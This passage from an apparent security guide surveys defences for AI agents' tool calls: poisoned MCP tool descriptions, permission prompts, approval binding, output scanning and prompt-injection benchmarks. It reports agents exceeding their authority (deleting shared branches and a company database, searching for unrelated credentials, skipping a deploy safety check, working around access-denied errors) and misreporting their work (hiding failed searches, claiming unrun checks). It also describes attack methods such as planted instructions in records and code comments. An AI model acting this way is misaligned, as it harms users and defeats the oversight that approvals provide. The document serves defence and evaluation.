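The comparison classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. (Song and colleagues' own list of errors, with 16 poisoned tools missed and 15 harmless ones flagged, gives slightly different rates.) Accuracy overstates how well any method works here, because three quarters of the tools were poisoned and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 75%. Measuring it against the other detectors is also somewhat unfair, because they had less information and weren't designed for tool descriptions. A larger model might do much better from the text alone.

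The false alarms would matter more in practice, because most tools are harmless. Suppose that 55 of 1,000 tools were poisoned, the share Hasan and colleagues found among servers. At the rates in the table, the method would flag about 53 poisoned tools and about 120 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. Nearly all the false alarms in the study came from descriptions that overstated what the code did. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look more closely at a tool, but it often means only that the developer exaggerated.

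The result also depends on which model does the comparing. The figures above are for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Phi-4, about the same size, flagged 31.0% of the harmless tools, and the older Vicuna-7B missed 98.1% of the poisoned ones. In two cases the planted text disrupted Qwen3-14B, and it failed to return a verdict.

TrustDesc, a system by Ye and colleagues, goes further and replaces the developer's description with a new one written from the code. It first isolates the code that the tool can reach. It removes comments and shortens long names, since an attacker could plant text there too, and has a model describe what remains. An agent then tests the claims in the new description, and the system deletes any that fail.

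The researchers applied TrustDesc to 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Generating a description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest of the three commercial models they tried, and cost $0.106 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Half of the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have given those descriptions a slight advantage, but they were clearly no worse than the originals. The researchers also ran TrustDesc on seven published examples of poisoned tools, and none of the planted instructions or misleading claims appeared in the new descriptions.

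The improvement in task success is less surprising given how incomplete the original definitions were. Seven of the 52 tools had no descriptions of their inputs, and another 19 had only minimal descriptions. One spreadsheet tool blocked unsafe formulas, but its description omitted this, so when the tool blocked a formula, the agent wrote it into the sheet with a different tool that had no such protection. With an accurate description, the agent could decline the task before calling any tool.

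Both methods assume that the code is available and not malicious. Song and colleagues' method approves a harmful tool if its description openly states the harm, and Ye and colleagues leave malicious code to malware scanners. Neither method works on remote servers whose code is private. This excludes many servers. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 they first sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account.

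### What metadata can and cannot show

A reviewer of a remote tool can see only its name, description and input schema. Yan tested how well a model can sort tools by their consequences from these. The goal was to let users set rules such as "never delete anything" without knowing which of their tools can delete. Three people labeled 120 tools by what each tool does (such as read, send, delete or spend), how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the instructions for Claude Sonnet 5 and tested the model on the other 100.

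The model chose exactly the same set of actions as the people for 69.0% of the unseen tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, but this figure doesn't count missing or extra secondary actions as errors. For example, if a tool mainly sends messages but can also delete them, the model's answer might be counted as correct even if it missed the deletion.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model repeatedly classified ten tools that Yan had picked as difficult, its action labels for five of them varied. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools in the set, so the error rate might be lower for an ordinary collection.

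Even a perfect score would not have shown that the tools were safe. The people who wrote the reference labels saw the same metadata as the model, and did not run the tools or read their code. If a tool was described as reading files but deleted them, the labelers and the model would both have labeled it "read", and the model's label would have counted as correct. Yan did not test deliberately misleading metadata, and concludes that the method is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The method is still useful for sorting tools whose metadata is accurate, for example to find those in a long list that can spend money.

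### Enabling only the tools a task needs

A server may offer dozens of tools when the user needs only two. Disabling the rest prevents the agent from calling them, and if the harness also withholds their definitions, the model never reads any instructions they contain. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic filter that hides tools whose descriptions don't fit the user's task. The filter reduced token use by about 40%, but attacks still succeeded at a relatively high rate. Such a filter can presumably be fooled by a description that claims to be relevant, a problem users avoid by picking tools themselves for a known purpose.

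Shi and colleagues' own defense, Tool-Guard, is meant for poisoned tools that remain enabled. Before each call, a model that doesn't see the tool descriptions checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether details such as the recipient come from the request or from earlier outputs. If a call fails this check, Tool-Guard has the agent plan again, keeping the tool it chose apart from the descriptions of the others. With Tool-Guard, attacks succeeded in at most a few percent of cases, but the agent used about 1.45 times the tokens and 3.7 times the running time. The researchers tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so a user of a current model might gain less for the same delay.

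The choice of tools matters even when every definition is accurate. *Windsurf MCP Integration*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that in 2025 the agent built into the code editor Windsurf could call any tool on a newly added MCP server without asking the user, and that no setting existed to make it ask. Connecting a server therefore meant approving every future call to it. In the post's demonstration, a comment planted in a code file led the agent to copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one.

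The Slack server in this demonstration came from Windsurf's own store, and the attack did not involve the server's tool definitions. A user who had identified the publisher, read every definition and inspected the code would still have been exposed. Windsurf let users disable individual tools, so turning off the one that posts messages would have prevented the leak.

The blogger reported the problem to Windsurf on 30 May 2025 and published it after receiving no update on its status. The company's chief executive then wrote that fixes were under way. The post does not record a completed fix, so Windsurf users should check whether a newly added tool now needs approval before it runs. The blogger recommends that a harness list a new server's tools and let the user set each one to run automatically, run only with approval or stay off, and notes that most other vendors already offered settings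 for individual tools.

### Recording the approved version and checking for changes

A user's approval covers only the tool definitions they read, and the model may later receive different ones. The simplest way to record what the user approved is to save a copy of the full definitions with the server's version number. A harness could compare each new list of tools with this copy and withhold anything that differs until the user has reviewed it. None of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined makes this comparison.

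Huang and colleagues recommend that publishers cryptographically sign their tool definitions and that harnesses refuse changes unless the tool is registered again. A signature proves who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher who turns malicious can still sign a poisoned update. The new version therefore needs the same review as the old one.

The COPEX results show why checking tools only at connection is not enough. Attacks in which a server changed its set of tools after connecting succeeded in 76.3% of trials. Attacks in which a tool's behavior changed after the agent had come to trust it succeeded in 56.3% of trials overall and 53.3% of those with GPT-5.5. These figures are approximate because a model judged the outcome for 15 of the 25 attack types, and a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases.

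In the smaller test with four models, the success rate of attacks using altered tool sets fell from 85% to 15% when a second model scanned each tool's definition at registration and every output. But this scanner read each definition only once, so it would have missed later edits to the definition of a tool it had already accepted. Song and colleagues' method also doesn't recheck a tool after it changes, although they suggest adding this.

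Repeating the check can be cheap. At TrustDesc's lowest price, generating new descriptions for all 14 tools of a widely used file server would cost about 18 cents and take six minutes. A user who runs a server locally can also keep the reviewed version and update only after another review. The operator of a remote server, however, can change the code at any time without changing the definition. Comparing definitions would not reveal such a change, which would show only in what the tool does with its inputs.

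## Checking inputs before a call runs

A tool that works as its definition describes can still do harm, because the agent chooses the inputs. The definition of a payment tool explains that it sends money, but only the input shows how much and to whom. The input also shows which file a tool will delete, which data an email will send outside the company and, often, which password or access token the agent will use. A user who approves a payment tool once and never checks its inputs has in effect approved every payment it can make.

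### Five cases from an incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its agents. In its post on auto mode, Anthropic adapts five cases from this log, none involving an attacker, to show what automated review in Claude Code should block.

In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and developers usually keep some branches on their own computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. A reviewer should ask whose branches the command will delete. The command has to address the server to delete branches there, so the reviewer can see that it affects more than the user's own machine. The user may not have meant that. The pattern is harder to judge because it doesn't list the branches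 it matches.

When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the deletion command specifies a job that the user's message didn't. The agent chose that job, so it should ask the user before running the command.

Another agent ran into a login error and began searching environment variables (settings that programs on a computer can read) and configuration files for other access tokens. The reviewer should ask whether the user gave the agent any of these credentials for this task. The search terms and locations show that the agent was looking for any token that worked, not for the cause of the error. A reviewer who worries only about deletions and payments would approve the search because it changes nothing. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. A reviewer could probably have questioned that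 agent's search more easily than its deletion request, which identified the storage volume only by a string of characters.

To share a script for debugging, the fourth agent prepared a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing code online. The reviewer should ask who will be able to read the script and whether the user chose to send it there. The command names the service and the file but doesn't show whether the script is confidential, so automated review blocks the post as a possible leak.

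In the last case, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. A reviewer who compares the two commands will find the added option and can ask whether the user agreed to it.

Anthropic's reviewing model treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. A person can apply the same rule by comparing the values in the input with the user's words. Agents choose most file names and search terms themselves, so nobody could question every one. The comparison is most useful when the action is hard to undo or affects other people.

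### Why a command may not show its effect

In all five cases, a reviewer could learn something important by reading the command, but that isn't always possible. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a common pair of commands that follow instructions in a project file called the Makefile. The Makefile's clean step deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and its entire history in another. Because the command is the same in both projects, a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell what it will delete.

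A malicious project can hide harmful actions behind an ordinary build command. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that starts a script hidden in a third-party package. The script reads the user's login key and changes the user's settings, but the permission prompt would show only the build command.

Commands can also have unstated effects even when nobody intends harm. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code install the packages for Vite, a widely used web development tool. The prompt showed the exact install command, but the installation also started a follow-on script and wrote a file into the project.

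Zhang and colleagues then compared 111 approval records with what the approved calls did. In 40 of them, the call had at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network, that the record did not state. A reviewer who knew what such commands generally do would have spotted the missing effects in 23 of the 40 cases, and one who also inspected the project's files beforehand would have spotted them in another four. In the other 13, even a diligent reviewer would have missed something. The researchers assembled these cases as a benchmark, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

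A reviewer can open the script that a command will run. Similarly, if an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's reviewing model judges the script's contents. Wu and colleagues go further with a system called Caper, which runs the command before anyone approves it. Caper saves the state of an isolated container, runs the command there without network access, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state.

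To test Caper, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When the model was instead asked to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables, and the report revealed this by showing that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB.

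A trial run of this kind works for local files but not for emails or payments, because restoring the container doesn't undo them. For these calls, the reviewer has to rely on what the prompt shows.

### What a permission prompt should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a prompt matter. They asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

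| What the prompt showed | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact input | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact input, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

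Showing the exact input helped, but people still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests, partly because two thirds of those requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps, which the input did not show. The consequence statement described what the call would do without labeling it a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction. After adjustment, its estimated advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but this may be due to chance, as the data are also compatible with a slightly higher miss rate for the statement. People took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, which would matter to someone who faces dozens a day.

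A good prompt should state the effect, the target, the destination, whether the user can undo the action, and what the user asked for. For the branch deletion, it might look like this (the names and numbers are invented):

```
Effect        Deletes 14 branches
Targets       login-fix, search-test, old-menu and 11 more (show all)
Destination   The team's shared server
Reversible    Only if someone has kept a copy
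You asked     "clean up old branches"
Command       (full text)
```

The "You asked" line quotes the user because the agent may have misread the request, and a prompt that stated only that the user had requested the deletion would repeat any misreading. Hossain and colleagues also recommend quoting the user's restriction word for word and linking each stated consequence to the recorded events behind it so the reviewer can check it.

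The line about reversibility responds to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Yet only 31.8% reported checking the file named in a request, and 25.2% reported focusing on the command or title. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should make reversibility clearer and distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

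Approval requests for some calls need more detail. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that publishes a makeup quiz for one student. The approval request lists the course, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the questions, which would change if anyone edited them, and the conditions that must still hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz. By comparison, a request to "approve deployment" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge.

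The reviewer must also be able to read the values. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline included every part of the input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. A harness could avoid this by wrapping long lines, so that users don't approve text that is out of view.

### Making sure the approved call is the one that runs

A clear approval prompt doesn't protect the user if it describes a different call from the one that runs. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that current coding agents write the summaries that users approve. An agent influenced by an attacker can therefore describe a harmless action and carry out a different one. The security company Checkmarx disclosed this problem in 2025. According to Weng, the vendors that received the report considered it outside the threats they defend against.

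Weng proposes that a separate program intercept the real call and write the approval prompt from it. The user would answer through a channel that the agent can't reach, and the approval would cover only that exact call. Some devices for storing cryptocurrency similarly show the payment on their own screen, so a compromised computer can't misrepresent it.

Weng built a prototype that analyzes commands and ties approvals to them, but assumed that other parts of the system would intercept every call and protect the prompt. The prototype issued a warning for 90.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary Unix programs. For most of those it flagged, it could report only that it could not inspect the command. It gave the same warning for 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use, usually because the program was not on its list of trusted tools. Adding programs to the list would reduce prompts, but every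 harmful command that passed without a warning used a program already on the list.

The problem is easier in a web browser, where an action often has a definite recipient or amount. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the website, recipient, amount and file from the form the agent is about to submit, ignoring the page's labels and the model's summary. It shows these facts on a card outside the web page, where the page can't alter them, and checks them again when it sends the form. Across several models, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of tests without the card and in none with it, and agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The researchers simulated the person who answers the prompt, so the result shows that the card held the right facts, but not that people would read them.

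The same call can have a different effect if the situation changes after the user approves it. For example, a mailing list may gain members before the agent sends the message. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this problem as stale consent. In tests on 1,377 calls proposed by real models, approving the tool, the session or the input allowed a broader and unsafe effect in 7.8% of cases. The tests used four controlled environments, so this might happen far less often in real use.

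A system can prevent changes to an approved call by saving it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the tool's name, the input and the assessed risk when it requests approval, and later runs the stored call. The agent can't change a payment amount, for example, after the user has agreed to it. But the facts behind an approval can still change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves payment of an invoice, after which the company blocks the vendor. The saved payment would still go through unless the system checked again. The paper's proposed system, EffectMatch, therefore cancels an approval if the relevant facts change. It also lets each approval authorize only one execution.

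EffectGuard, the safeguard in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, does a dry run to find out exactly what a call would affect and asks the user to approve that effect. Just before the call runs, it checks again and cancels the approval only if the effect has become broader, because canceling after any change would block many harmless calls. In the tests, it allowed no unsafe broader effects and blocked no harmless calls. It has to work out an effect without causing it, which may be difficult for an outside service that offers no preview.

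### Automatic checks of inputs

Software can check some properties of an input without human review. The simplest check compares the input with the tool's schema. It can reject an email without a recipient or a payment whose amount is a word, but it can't determine whether the recipient or amount is correct. Presumably, all the agents' calls in Anthropic's five cases would have passed, since each was a valid command.

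A stricter check restricts input values, for example by setting a maximum payment, listing approved recipients or confining the agent to one folder. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that software can enforce a rule such as "read only files in this project" exactly. Deciding whether a file elsewhere on the computer is relevant to fixing a bug requires judging what the user wants. Permitted values can also be wrong. For example, an agent that pays an approved supplier twice for the same invoice may stay within every limit.

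Researchers have tried to automate part of that judgment by comparing each input with the user's request. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests such a checker, IntentFlow, on 110 tasks in which planted text tried to change a value in the call. The model proposed the attacker's value 17 times, and IntentFlow blocked all 17 calls. It let 48 of 50 harmless email tasks run. However, the researchers supplied the correct account of what the user wanted, so the test skipped the difficult step of inferring it from the request. With only 17 harmful calls, IntentFlow's true blocking rate could be as low as about 82%.

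Another approach is to check where each value came from. The system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) runs a call only if it can trace the authority for the values, the effect and the call itself. An attacker's web page then can't set a payment's destination just because the agent has read it. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the agent is doing the task correctly. If the user types the wrong account number, the number comes from an authorized source, but the payment still goes to the wrong person.

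Scanning for sensitive data works best when the data has a recognizable form. Access tokens and private keys often follow fixed patterns, and Caper checks a command's output for them before the agent receives it. The same kind of scan could check an email before it is sent. But a pattern scan would miss a confidential business plan, and it would probably have let the agent post the script on GitHub Gist if the script contained no passwords. It may also flag legitimate work, such as saving a new token in the settings file where it belongs.

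Each check leaves some cases undecided, so a harness can combine the checks with a permission prompt. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system that sanitizes the input, then compares the call with general rules and rules for the current task. When the rules don't settle whether to allow the call, the agent pauses for the user to decide, and the system blocks the call if the user does not reply in time.

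## Checking outputs before the agent acts on them

Even when a user approves the right call with the right input, the tool's output can cause harm. It may contain a prompt injection, or it may be wrong, incomplete or falsely reassuring, and the agent may rely on it in later steps. A check that catches prompt injections often misses these errors, and vice versa.

Reco, which sells security software, found an example of prompt injection while testing Anthropic's Fable model. While preparing a follow-up message for a user, the agent read a customer record containing a note with an instruction to look up another company's deals, which had nothing to do with the user's request. The agent ran the search and described it to the user as a quick check to avoid a clash with an existing deal. The search changed nothing and the agent gave a plausible reason for it, so a user reading along might not have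 objected.

The second failure can be a simple mix-up of units. An example tool in the Model Context Protocol specification returns a temperature in Celsius. If a server put a Fahrenheit reading of 40 in that field, a cold day would look like a heatwave, and an agent organizing a school trip might cancel it.

Errors like this can happen without an attacker, because a tool can only report the data it has access to, which may be out of date or incomplete. For example, Terraform gave Alexey Grigorev's agent a list of new resources that was correct according to the records on his new computer but wrong about the live website.

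An agent may also get no output and carry on anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message didn't mention this, which would leave users with an answer that wrongly appeared to be researched. At maximum reasoning effort, this happened ten times as often with GPT-5.6 Sol as with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

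Even an accurate output doesn't help if the agent disregards it. In another of OpenAI's tests, where the agent ran into a barrier such as a denied-access error, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also began by looking for a way around a login problem. The error message it received was correct, so only a check of the agent's next call could have caught the mistake.

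### Why approving a call does not cover its output

A permission prompt appears before the call runs, so the user can't review the output. The user sees the address of a web page or the terms of a search, but not the text that will come back. Opening the page first helps only a little, because its owner can change it before the agent reads it or show the agent a different version.

Permission systems also concentrate on calls that change something, while planted text often arrives through calls that only read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. Claude Code's automated review makes the same distinction. According to Anthropic, file reads and text searches skip the reviewing model because they can't change anything, though the model does review web fetches and calls to outside tools. Whoever wrote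 a file can still influence what the agent does after reading it, even if it is sensible to treat the read itself as harmless.

Checking the agent's next call isn't always enough either. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticizes security tests that grade only the next call, because the harmful call may come three steps later or use a different tool. A person who watches the agent just after it opens a suspicious page may therefore see nothing wrong.

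In Claude Code, the model that reviews the agent's actions doesn't see tool outputs. Anthropic removes them, along with the agent's explanations, so the reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Text planted in a file therefore can't influence the reviewer directly. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent follows it, the reviewer can still see that the user never asked for this.

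Because the reviewer doesn't see tool outputs or the agent's explanations, it can't check whether the agent has understood its results. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job using an ID the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID by searching the cluster or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the outputs helps the reviewer resist prompt injection. When Anthropic tried including the outputs and explanations, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced its decisions.

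### Validating the format

The easiest check is to compare the output with the tool's schema, but an instruction planted in a free-text field can still pass. A developer can prevent this by replacing free text with a fixed list of values. If the only permitted weather conditions are "sunny", "cloudy" and "rain", nobody can plant an instruction in that field. This works for weather reports but not for emails, which need free text.

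Format checks catch few plausible errors. A permitted temperature range would exclude 400 degrees, but it would accept 40 in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The MCP specification lets a server attach the time content was last modified, so a harness could warn about stale data. However, the timestamp is optional, and a carelessly built server may supply the wrong one.

The schema also covers only part of a result. In MCP, it applies to the structured data, but the specification recommends that servers return the same data again as ordinary text, for compatibility with older harnesses. A result can also contain images, audio and links. If the harness validates the structured data and then passes the text to the model, the model reads text that the harness hasn't checked. The check protects the agent only if the harness withholds everything it hasn't validated from the model.

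Tools can report their own failures. An MCP result may include an error flag and a message such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", and the specification recommends passing such messages to the model so that it can correct its input. But a tool can flag only the errors it detects. A search for a misspelled customer name will usually return an empty list with no error flag, and the agent may conclude that the customer doesn't exist.

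### Scanning for planted instructions

In Claude Code's automated review, a separate detector scans file contents, web pages, shell output and the results of outside tools before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector adds a warning to distrust the text and return to what the user asked for.

The agent still receives the suspicious text. Removing it would be safer, but legitimate outputs are full of instructions, such as an error message with a request to pick a later date or a project's setup guide with a list of commands to run. A detector that deleted every instruction would stop the agent from doing its job. A mistaken warning does little harm because the agent still receives the content.

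An attacker therefore has to evade the detector or get the agent to comply despite the warning, and then get it to make a call that the reviewing model classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than defeating either layer alone. That seems right, but Anthropic's post on building auto mode gives error rates only for the reviewing model, so readers can't tell how much the detector contributes.

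A main agent may also receive results from subagents, helper agents that do parts of its work. A subagent may start with a harmless task and then read a planted instruction, so the reviewing model checks everything the subagent did before its results reach the main agent. If the reviewing model finds a problem, it puts a warning before the results but does not discard them.

Scanning a tool's output for instructions will not catch a false number or an incomplete list, because neither contains instructions. The scan may also miss planted text that resembles ordinary advice.

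### Labeling outside content

A harness can instead label outside text for the model as data rather than instructions. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Labels add almost no overhead because they take only a few words per result.

However, a label works only if the model follows it, as with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. In Reco's test, the agent followed the planted note even though its standing instructions told it to treat the contents of records as data, never to follow instructions in them, and to flag any it found. This is one example from a security vendor, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

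Deciding what to label is also hard. The harness can identify which server returned a result but usually not who wrote each part of it. MCP's optional content annotations cover the intended audience, priority and date, but not the author. A mail server returns messages from the user's manager and from strangers in the same form. If the harness labels them all as untrusted, the agent may refuse to act on the manager's email even when the user has asked it to.

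### Processing outside content separately

A stricter approach keeps the outside text away from the main agent. Salerno and colleagues describe a framework by Kravchenko and colleagues that opens a disposable branch of the agent's work to process untrusted data. The branch returns a result in a fixed format, the framework validates it, and the main agent continues without reading the original text.

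For example, a user might want to know how much a supplier charges. The branch reads the supplier's email and returns one number. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts, that instruction is discarded with the branch. The branch could still follow the instruction while running, so it shouldn't have access to tools that can send or delete anything.

Separation limits what an outsider can make the agent do, but the number may still be wrong. The supplier can put any amount in its email, and the branch may pick the subtotal instead of the total.

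The branch also takes more work than a label. The harness has to run a model an extra time, and somebody has to decide in advance what form the answer should take. That is easy for an amount or a date, but a user who asks what is interesting in 50 customer reviews needs free text, which can carry an instruction into the main agent's context. The branch also drops details that nobody thought to request, such as a line in the email saying that the supplier has changed banks.

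### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, ran the most direct published comparison of how well current products withstand planted text. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Trajectory Labs had tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

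| Harness and setting | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, automated review | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automated review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Even without automated review, the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Automated review then had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero is mostly evidence about the models and only weak evidence about the scanning and review around them. The setting made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks with full access and 42 under automated review.

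The count of zero also doesn't rule out rare successes. Running one scenario ten times provides much less information than running ten different scenarios, so it is more cautious to treat the result as zero successes in 72 scenarios. About 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Attacks designed for one Claude model might carry over better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, but Anthropic may also have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors. A real attacker targeting Opus 5 would tune the attack on Opus 5.

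The evaluation also did not test the browser safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own products. Both harnesses used the same simple set of browser tools, which Trajectory Labs wrote. This made the comparison more even, but people who use either company's own browser extension have protections that the test left out. This omission probably matters more for OpenAI, because attacks on browser tasks succeeded more often against its models.

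OpenAI released a new version of its automated review in the week before Anthropic published its results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's own figures and later models

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the evaluation directly, but it had published its own figures for GPT-5.6 four days before Anthropic's post. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), instructions planted in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of cases, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The 3.77% is close to Trajectory Labs's 5.83%, but the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's may not have included automated review.

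GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reduced the 3.77% figure to 0.21%. OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the test may favor OpenAI's models. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan is probably a better guide. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing several attempts is realistic because an attacker who can email the user can do so repeatedly.

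Claude models have also become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own software, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

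In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a coding environment. But when the agent worked through a graphical screen, the attack succeeded at least once in 57.1% of tests with 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. A low attack success rate for a coding agent may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent that clicks through web pages resists attacks.

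An attacker may also succeed without giving the model any instructions. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time against Opus 5 under automated review. The model ran its own code in an environment the attacker had prepared and never followed planted text, so a scan for instructions would probably have found nothing.

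### When a person should read the result

Nobody can read everything an agent receives when it opens hundreds of files. Human review is most useful before the agent takes a step that can't be undone and before anyone accepts its report that the work is finished.

Before an irreversible step, the user should read both the tool call and the result it depends on. If the agent is about to pay an invoice, the user should open the invoice, consider who could have written it, and check whether the bank details match those on earlier invoices. If the agent is about to delete every file that a search found, the user should look at the list and check that the search covered the right folder. The user should also check empty or surprisingly short results, because the agent may treat "no other users found" as permission to go ahead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to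 live infrastructure themselves.

The agent can help by pausing at such points. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a written policy on when to ask first, for example before making a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But the policy relies on the model to judge when it applies, and an agent that has accepted a wrong result may not ask.

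The agent's final report needs checking because the agent writes it after reading all the outputs, including any that misled it. An attacker may also want to influence the report. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a competition in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. A user who relied on the agent's summary would have missed all the successful attacks, although the competition used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

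An agent's reports can be false even without an attacker. OpenAI tested how often its models misrepresented their work in coding tasks, such as by claiming to have run a check they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the model gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. At 4.6%, a user who accepts dozens of summaries a week could still expect an occasional false one, at least on work as difficult as the test.

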